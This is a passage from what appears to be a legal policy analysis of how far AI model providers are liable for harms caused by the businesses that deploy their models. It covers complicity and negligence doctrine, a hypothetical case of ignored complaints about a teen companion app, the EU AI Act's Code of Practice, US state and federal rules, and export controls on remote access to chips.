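| Falcone | Some customers ran illegal stills | No knowledge of the conspiracy charged | None proved | Convictions reversed |
| Direct Sales | One doctor was selling morphine illegally | That doctor's sales | Discounts, bulk offers, sales advice | Conviction upheld |
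| Rochester | Certain pharmacies were diverting opioids | Those pharmacies' sales | Continued shipments, suppressed reports | Chief executive convicted |
| Taamneh | A terrorist group used the platforms | None to the nightclub attack | None | Claim dismissed |
| Smith & Wesson | Some dealers sold to traffickers | No particular sales identified | None | Claim barred |

Conspiracy requires an agreement and an intention to bring about the crime. Aiding and abetting does not require an agreement, but the supplier must knowingly take part in the wrong in a way that helps it succeed. Under either test, knowing that some customers misbehave is far from enough for liability. The plaintiff or prosecutor must usually point to an identifiable wrong and to something the supplier did to promote it.

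Conway decided Garcia two weeks before the Smith & Wesson ruling. She accepted that inaction could count as assistance if it was a substantial factor in causing the wrong. That view would be harder to defend now, but the Supreme Court was interpreting federal statutes, so state courts may still apply their own law more broadly.

### Three complaints and no reply

Suppose a deployer runs a companionship app for teenagers on a provider's API. Over two months, a parent, a doctor and a school each send the provider records of conversations in which the app encouraged a different child to self-harm. The provider logs the complaints but does nothing else, and a fourth child is then seriously injured.

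The provider probably isn't complicit under the Supreme Court's cases. It has good evidence of a problem with one identified deployer, which is more than Mexico showed about the gun makers. But it supplied the same service as before and did nothing to encourage the harm. The answer might be different if, after the third complaint, the provider had offered the deployer a discount for more traffic from teenagers or helped it get around a safety filter. Either act would resemble the wholesaler's advice to Tate to split his order.

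The family might do better arguing that the provider is liable as a component supplier, which does not depend on the complaints. The family would have to show that the model was defective or that the provider had substantially participated in designing the app. The argument would fail if the deployer had instructed a model that was not defective to encourage self-harm, even though the provider had ignored three complaints about this.

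### Negligence

To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused an injury as a result. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the defendant knew about the danger or wanted the deployer to succeed. In Garcia, Judge Conway found a duty plausible because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

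Courts sometimes explain reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose it costs the provider $5,000 to test the app and question the deployer, a serious injury amounts to $4 million, and an inquiry would prevent half of such injuries:

| Chance that the app seriously injures someone this year | Expected harm prevented | Is it careless to skip the $5,000 inquiry? |
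|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, with no complaints | $200 | No |
| 0.25% | $5,000 | Break-even |
| 5%, after three credible complaints | $100,000 | Yes |

The provider therefore has to look into this deployer, though it can leave most others alone without being careless. The family would still have to prove that an inquiry would have prevented the injury. The provider could argue that the deployer would have switched to another model the same day, much as a distributor can argue that the tablets would have been supplied anyway to fill genuine prescriptions.

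In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for AI developers. Much of the earlier legal writing on AI supported strict liability or other alternatives. He argues that negligence suits general-purpose models better because it is flexible and takes account of benefits to people other than the developer.

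Suppose a provider earns $1 million from supplying small clinics, whose patients gain $10 million in better care. The clinics' use of the model also causes $2 million in harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Under strict liability, the provider would have to pay for that harm, so it would lose $1 million overall and stop supplying the clinics. Patients would lose $10 million in better care to avoid $2 million in harm. Under negligence, the provider would keep supplying the clinics, but the injured patients would receive nothing from it. Garcia's suit made both strict liability and negligence claims, and the best argument for strict liability is that it compensates people who are injured. It would also give the provider a reason to look for precautions that nobody has thought of yet.

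Ramakrishnan proposes that courts change negligence law in two ways. The first would let people recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a human who commits a serious wrong. The second would let a plaintiff reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something that closely resembles a crime or clearly defeats reasonable expectations of safety.

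The second change would help the family if the provider had deleted its logs, but it is harder to apply when two companies shaped the app's behavior. A jury would need to know whether the encouragement came from the model or from the deployer's instructions, and each company would blame the other. A court could require each company to produce the records it controls, so that neither benefits from uncertainty about the source.

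### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Some economists would place liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses this argument against a US Senate bill that would make AI providers liable for securities violations committed with their tools unless they took reasonable preventive steps. A brokerage firm already has compliance staff and knows what it is using the model for, while the provider would have to guard against every possible violation by every customer. Cato also warns that plaintiffs would sue the provider simply because it has more money.

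The argument works well for securities firms, but which party can take a precaution at the lowest cost can depend on the precaution. Suppose 20 toymakers use the same model. Each could add an age setting for $5,000, or $100,000 in total, while the provider would spend $500,000 on a general system to do this for every kind of toy, so the toymakers should add the setting. But if the model becomes unsafe in long conversations, the provider should fix it, because retraining the model once would cost $300,000, while 20 separate filters at $40,000 each would cost $800,000.

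In the example with three complaints, the deployer may still be able to fix the app most cheaply, but it hasn't done so, and the provider can block the next request at almost no cost. Making only the deployer pay would leave the provider no financial reason to block it. It would make more sense to hold the deployer responsible for designing the app safely and the provider responsible for how it responds to the complaints.

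Liability also affects a deployer's decisions only if the deployer has enough money to pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. Its chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney.

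Suppose a deployer has $1 million and a 5 percent chance of causing a $4 million injury. The expected harm is $200,000, but the deployer can lose only $1 million, so it expects to pay $50,000. It won't spend $100,000 on a precaution that would remove the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $200,000 in expected harm. A contract that requires the deployer to cover the provider's losses is worth little once the deployer is bankrupt. Mandatory insurance could reduce both problems, because the insurer would have money to pay claims and a reason to inspect the app.

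### The therapist's duty

In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), Anat Lior suggests borrowing a duty from psychotherapy. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a patient told university clinicians that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians told the campus police, who questioned him and let him go, but nobody warned her. After he killed her, California's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person once they determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger to that person. According to Lior, 29 states now impose a duty to warn or protect, and another 17 permit therapists to give warnings.

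Lior considers applying this duty to AI companies whose users appear dangerous. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia over disturbing conversations but decided not to tell the police because the conversations did not meet its threshold for immediate risk. In February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Lior would start with a narrow duty for conversations that a company's systems have already flagged. She acknowledges that violence is hard to predict, that many threats name no victim, and that a broader duty would encourage surveillance.

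Some of these difficulties are smaller when the danger comes from a deployer. A provider can't test whether a stranger will commit murder, but it can test whether an app still encourages children to self-harm. It can also question a company without revealing anyone's private conversation. In the example, the provider wouldn't escape the duty by leaving the complaints unread, because the duty also covers what it "should determine".

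The comparison with a therapist is weakest on the relationship. A therapist has taken on the care of a particular patient, while a provider may know a deployer only as a paying customer. The people at risk are also a large group of teenagers whose names the provider doesn't know. A court might reasonably find these differences too great for the comparison to hold. Ordinary negligence would lead to much the same result as the comparison, without treating the provider as the deployer's therapist.

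### The incentive not to look

Monitoring can increase a provider's legal risk because it creates evidence of what the provider knew. Conway's ruling cites several cases against banks that illustrate this. In one, a federal appeals court held that a bank did not have actual knowledge of fraud merely because it disregarded red flags on a customer's account. In another, a Wells Fargo investigator had looked into a customer's accounts and quickly concluded that the activity was unusual, but the bank failed to act. The investigator's conclusion helped the plaintiff show that the bank plausibly knew of the customer's fraud.

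Warnings from competitors can have the same effect. In a third case, the evidence of Wells Fargo's knowledge included an information request from another bank, SunTrust, under Section 314(b). A model provider that joins a system for sharing warnings may therefore increase its liability if it ignores the warnings it receives.

A lawsuit against Google over its own Gemini chatbot shows how automated flags can become evidence. Jonathan Gavalas died by suicide, and his father alleges that Google's systems flagged Jonathan's account 38 times in five weeks but that Google never restricted it. If Google had run no classifier, the father would have had no flags to cite, though he could have argued that Google was careless not to run one.

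The law already limits deliberate ignorance as a defense. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant counts as knowing a fact if it believes the fact is probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A provider might meet that test if it told staff to stop opening complaints after the third one, but probably not if it kept no logs because its customers wanted privacy.

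The size of a provider's incentive to monitor depends on the liability rule. Suppose a provider has 1,000 deployers, and 10 of them will each cause $1 million in harm. Monitoring costs $500,000 and identifies eight of the 10. Dropping those eight costs another $400,000 in profit.

| Rule | Provider's cost if it doesn't monitor | Provider's cost if it monitors and acts |
|---|---|---|
| It pays only for harm it knew about and ignored | $0 | $900,000 |
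| It pays for harm that reasonable monitoring would have prevented | $8 million | $900,000 |
| As above, but courts also blame it half the time for the two cases that monitoring would miss | $9 million | $1.9 million |
| As above, with a safe harbor for providers that monitor properly | $9 million | $900,000 |

Under the first rule, a provider that cares only about money doesn't monitor, even though monitoring would cost $900,000 and prevent $8 million in harm. A safe harbor (legal protection for companies that meet a set standard) would not change this, because the provider already pays nothing for harm it doesn't know about. A duty to inquire would, because the provider would then pay for harm it should have found.

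A safe harbor becomes useful once that duty exists. In the third row, monitoring already costs the provider less than not monitoring, but it still faces $1 million in liability for cases it had no reasonable way to catch. It might respond by dropping every deployer that raises the slightest doubt. Protecting documented, good-faith decisions, as the 2022 opioid settlement did for distributors, gives the provider less reason to do so.

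The safe harbor should depend on how the provider responded to warnings. Masters had a good program on paper, and a provider that had an excellent classifier but left its alerts unread would deserve no more protection. But the standard can't require the provider to be right every time. If it tested the companionship app after the first complaint, recorded the results and reasonably cleared the deployer, it should keep the protection even if a child was later hurt. It would have to investigate again if it received a second complaint.

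Ramakrishnan warns that liability may also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks in their own models. He therefore considers liability alone inadequate and wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers investigate properly. A duty to inquire about deployers has the same problem, because a court can judge what a provider should have found only if someone knows what there was to find.

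Outside complaints make the duty to inquire easier to enforce because the parent, the doctor and the school would have their own copies of what they sent. The provider could not eliminate that evidence by keeping fewer logs, but it could still discourage complaints by publishing no address for them or by accepting them only from customers. The duty should therefore require the provider to accept complaints from anyone and send a dated acknowledgment. This would work even if a deployer's contract forbids the provider to store conversations.

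## The EU AI Act and American statutes: what the law asks of model providers

A legislature can require suppliers to make inquiries before anyone gets hurt, as Congress did in 2018 when it wrote the duty to report suspicious drug orders into statute. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States appears to have a law that requires model providers in general to monitor the businesses that use their models. The EU requires some monitoring of the most advanced models, but not of each customer. American state laws have focused on catastrophes, and the one new federal rule that depends on who the customer is applies to chips rather than models.

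### What EU law makes providers tell deployers

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses some familiar words differently. Under the Act, a company that builds someone else's model into its own product is a "downstream provider", and an organization that uses a finished AI system in its work is a "deployer". FoloToy would be a downstream provider, and a school that bought a tutoring app would be a deployer.

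The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the Act's basic rule for general-purpose models, as amended in July 2026. The model provider must give businesses like FoloToy enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum information required, including the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, and its acceptable use policy.

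This could help a careful toymaker learn about a model's faults before building on it, but Article 53 does not require the provider to find out what the toymaker is building or check that it follows the policy. The provider must cooperate with the authorities, but has no duty under this article to tell them about a customer it distrusts. Developers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source license do not have to supply the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

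The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. The maker of such a system must have a written agreement with its component suppliers covering the information and technical access the maker needs. The July amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

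A business can also take on a provider's duties by changing what it bought. If a bank turns a general chatbot into a tool for scoring loan applicants, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system. A business that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new model only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at fine-tuning that takes roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

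The compute threshold for counting as a provider is far too high to catch a business that removes a model's safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research showing that fine-tuning can undo safety training cheaply, sometimes by accident, and that it typically uses less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training. If a model was trained with 10^25 operations, a business would have to use about 3.3 × 10^24 to count as a provider. Fine-tuning at 1 percent would use 10^23, about 33 times less.

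### The most advanced models

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a threshold now under review according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit.

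A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Independent experts wrote it, and signing is voluntary. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, contained about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission by other means that it does.

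The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that comes closest to a duty to monitor deployers. Signatories must keep gathering information about a model's abilities and effects after release, to judge whether its systemic risks are still acceptable. They must consider 11 suggested methods but need not use them all. These include analyzing logged prompts and replies while protecting privacy, and collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow.

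Providers have firmer duties toward their own products. A signatory that builds its model into its own system must monitor the model there. OpenAI therefore has to monitor its models inside ChatGPT, but the chapter has no equivalent rule for a bear sold by FoloToy. Signatories must also keep a description of how the model fits into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information", so a provider that never asks its customers about their systems has little to record.

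The monitoring also targets four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. A toy that tells one child where to find knives would be unlikely to qualify.

### Reporting serious incidents

The Code's rules on incidents reach further, because a serious incident can involve a single person. Signatories must send the AI Office a first report within a fixed time after learning that their model was involved, directly or indirectly:

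| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The first report must describe the harm, the chain of events and what the provider has done about it. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

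The companionship app's provider, which ignored three complaints, would have 15 days to report the fourth child's injury once it learned of its model's role, if the injury happened in the EU and the provider had signed the Code. The earlier complaints might also have required reports if the children's mental health had suffered seriously. However, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear.

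Because the deadline runs from the day the provider learns of its model's involvement, a provider could postpone it by not looking for incidents. The Code limits this by requiring signatories to review outside sources, such as police reports, news stories and social media. They must also tell deployers, users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so signatories have one less reason to stay silent. They must keep what they gather about incidents for at least five years, so they would not have the excuse that Faber accepted for the drug distributors' missing files.

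The Code contains much less about ending supply. If a model's systemic risks become unacceptable, the signatory must take measures such as tightening its license or withdrawing the model. The signatory may also limit API access to vetted users, which the chapter lists only as an example of a safeguard. The chapter does not specify when a provider must cut off one dangerous customer while continuing to serve the rest.

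The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2, 2025, including Kumma's original model, GPT-4o, have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Such fines are a serious threat, but they would punish a provider for poor documentation, weak risk management or a missing report. A provider that met those duties but never checked what a toymaker had built would apparently face no fine.

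### State laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

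SB 53 does not require a developer to vet or monitor its customers. But a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If its framework promises to verify everyone who gets access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, that promise becomes enforceable. As with Masters' manual, enforcing a company's own promises gives it a reason to promise less.

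New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to SB 53, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Both laws could face a federal challenge, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to contest state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

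Colorado took a different approach in a 2024 law on AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The law would have required developers to give their customers documentation, and to warn both customers and the state's attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination. Legislators postponed the law and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one, due to apply from January 2027. Under both laws, the developer explains its system to the deployer, and the deployer answers to the people affected.

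California has also regulated some deployers directly. SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that offer companion chatbots to the public. These companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An injured user can sue the company. If the company runs its chatbot on another developer's model, these duties fall on the company, not the developer.

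### Federal law and the FTC's inquiry

A federal statute on child sexual abuse material is the nearest American parallel to the duty to report suspicious orders. An online service that has actual knowledge of such material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse. But the statute expressly does not require the service to monitor its users or search for the material, whereas a drug distributor must look for suspicious orders.

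The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC has not accused either company of failing to supervise its deployers.

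The FTC could build such a case on deception. If a company claims to monitor and enforce its rules, as OpenAI did after PIRG's test of Kumma, but hardly monitors at all, the FTC could argue that it misled the public. A case based on unfairness would be harder, because the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The last requirement would be harder to meet for a general-purpose model because its benefits are large.

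The FTC tried to hold an AI supplier responsible for what its customers might do, then reversed itself. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving its subscribers the means to post fake reviews, and Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering its review-writing feature. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation. The reversal suggests that the present FTC would want more than proof that a tool could be misused, but providers can't rely on it because a later commission could change course again.

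Two bills in Congress would move liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let injured people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. A deployer would be liable if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish enough about how the systems work. Neither bill appears to have become law.

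### A rule based on who the customer is

Computing power is the only part of the AI supply chain where American law now makes supply depend directly on who the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import advanced American chips could therefore rent them in another country.

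A rule in force since November 19, 2026 closes much of this gap. According to BIS (2026), its purpose is to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the test. A supplier needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if both of these are true:

- The supplier knows the chips will go into a data center that provides computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
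- The data center provides those companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation.

One Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. BIS adds together data centers that are linked and run as one system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between two connected buildings. But a customer could apparently still avoid it by renting 700 chips from each of four unrelated operators, much as pharmacies split their orders among distributors.

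If a data center bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, it also needs a license for the new use. Data centers that already served such companies must get one within 90 days, by about February 17, 2027.

"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer it from a supplier's deliberate avoidance of the facts. BIS has long told exporters to look for red flags, such as a buyer who offers cash for an expensive item that would normally be financed, and not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from giving them information. Suppliers don't have to investigate every customer, but one that notices a red flag has to resolve it before shipping, which is close to what Pillard required of Masters.

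BIS had already applied a headquarters test to chip shipments. In May 2026 it confirmed that subsidiaries of companies based in the restricted countries need a license wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Under a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, a recipient of certain chips licensed for sale to China must itself run "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep out unauthorized remote users.

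A supplier can apply such a test without reading anyone's data or guessing what the customer intends. But the test treats all companies from a restricted country alike, whether they design weapons or recommend films. It would not have affected a Singapore company like FoloToy, and a customer could evade it with a shell company.

It is unclear whether the November rule covers a company that buys only a model's answers. The rule removed an export classification for model weights that BIS had created in January 2025 and never enforced. Anthropic's ban on customers owned by Chinese companies uses much the same test, but it is the company's own policy.

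### Regulating the provider or the deployer

Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, ask how lawmakers should divide these duties. Their argument covers businesses that modify a model, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to new tools, but not businesses that use a model unchanged. However, their examples of modification include changing the instructions a model receives, which almost every deployer does.

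They expect rules for model providers to be necessary. There are few providers, they have money and expertise, and many already monitor their customers to some extent. A law could require a provider to vet a business before letting it fine-tune a model. It could also require the provider to watch for forbidden changes, such as training on data about biological weapons, and if it finds any, to revoke access, tell the regulator, or both.

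A provider could also leave a margin, which the paper calls a buffer, for what customers might do. Suppose a provider considers a model safe to release if it scores below 60 on a test of hacking ability, and fine-tuning can add up to 15 points. A model that scores 50 looks safe but could reach 65 after a customer fine-tunes it, so the provider should set its limit at 45.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. No provider can predict every modification, and some of the measures are impractical for models that anyone can download. Providers might forbid useful changes to protect themselves, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove that they were monitoring them. A regulator that can act only against the provider has no direct way to stop a reckless customer. An AI company might also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent company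 to do.

The opposing view is that lawmakers should regulate deployers directly, because harm depends on how someone uses a model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument about harm in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the sender will use it for marketing or fraud, since the harmful part may be a link the sender adds later. They conclude that most defenses belong where the misuse happens.

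Rules that apply directly to deployers suit many of them well, such as banks, which already have a regulator that understands lending. Honest businesses would also know from such rules what to do, and the rules would cover companies that use downloaded models.

But there are many deployers. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models alone had more than 18,000 business customers by late 2023, according to figures that Williams and colleagues cite. An agency that inspected 100 of them a year would need 180 years to inspect them all. If it waited for complaints instead, some people would already have been hurt. A small company may also be unable to find or fix a fault in a model it can use only through an API.

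Williams and colleagues would therefore start with voluntary guidance and duties for providers, and add direct duties for a few deployers if modified models continued to cause harm. A deployer would be covered only if the original model was already regulated and the deployer either knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had other reason to think its changes created an unacceptable risk. Covered deployers would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or under control.

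A deployer that deliberately disabled a model's protections against self-harm might meet this test. FoloToy probably would not, since it seems to have been careless about safeguards rather than to have removed them. The proposal is aimed mainly at dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it suits those better than badly designed products for children.

Under U.S. drug law, the DEA polices pharmacies itself and also makes distributors watch them. Both approaches have gaps when applied to AI. A model provider can cut off access only to its own model, and a regulator with power over toymakers may not learn what an AI toy bear says until somebody buys one.

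### The duties compared

The table covers rules in force in December 2026, plus New York's, which is due to start in January 2027. The last row shows the drug rule for comparison.

| Law | What the supplier must find out | Whom it must tell | When it must stop supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | The model's abilities and limits, but nothing about the customer | Businesses that build on the model; authorities on request | No rule for individual customers |
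| EU AI Act, systemic risk, as the Code interprets it | Systemic risks after release, and serious incidents | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, first within 2 to 15 days | When the model's systemic risks are unacceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if danger is imminent | No rule, unless its own framework promises it |
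| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | A new state office, within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
| Federal law on child sexual abuse material | Nothing, as it has no duty to search | The national clearinghouse, once it has actual knowledge | No rule for ending a customer's access |
| FTC Act | Whatever it needs to know to keep its public claims true | The FTC, on demand | No fixed rule; continued supply could be unfair or break a public promise |
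| Chip rule of November 2026 | Whether red flags point to restricted customers above the threshold | BIS, by applying for a license | When it knows the chips will serve such customers above the threshold and has no license |
| Drug distributors | Whether an order is suspicious | The DEA | When it can't clear up the suspicion |
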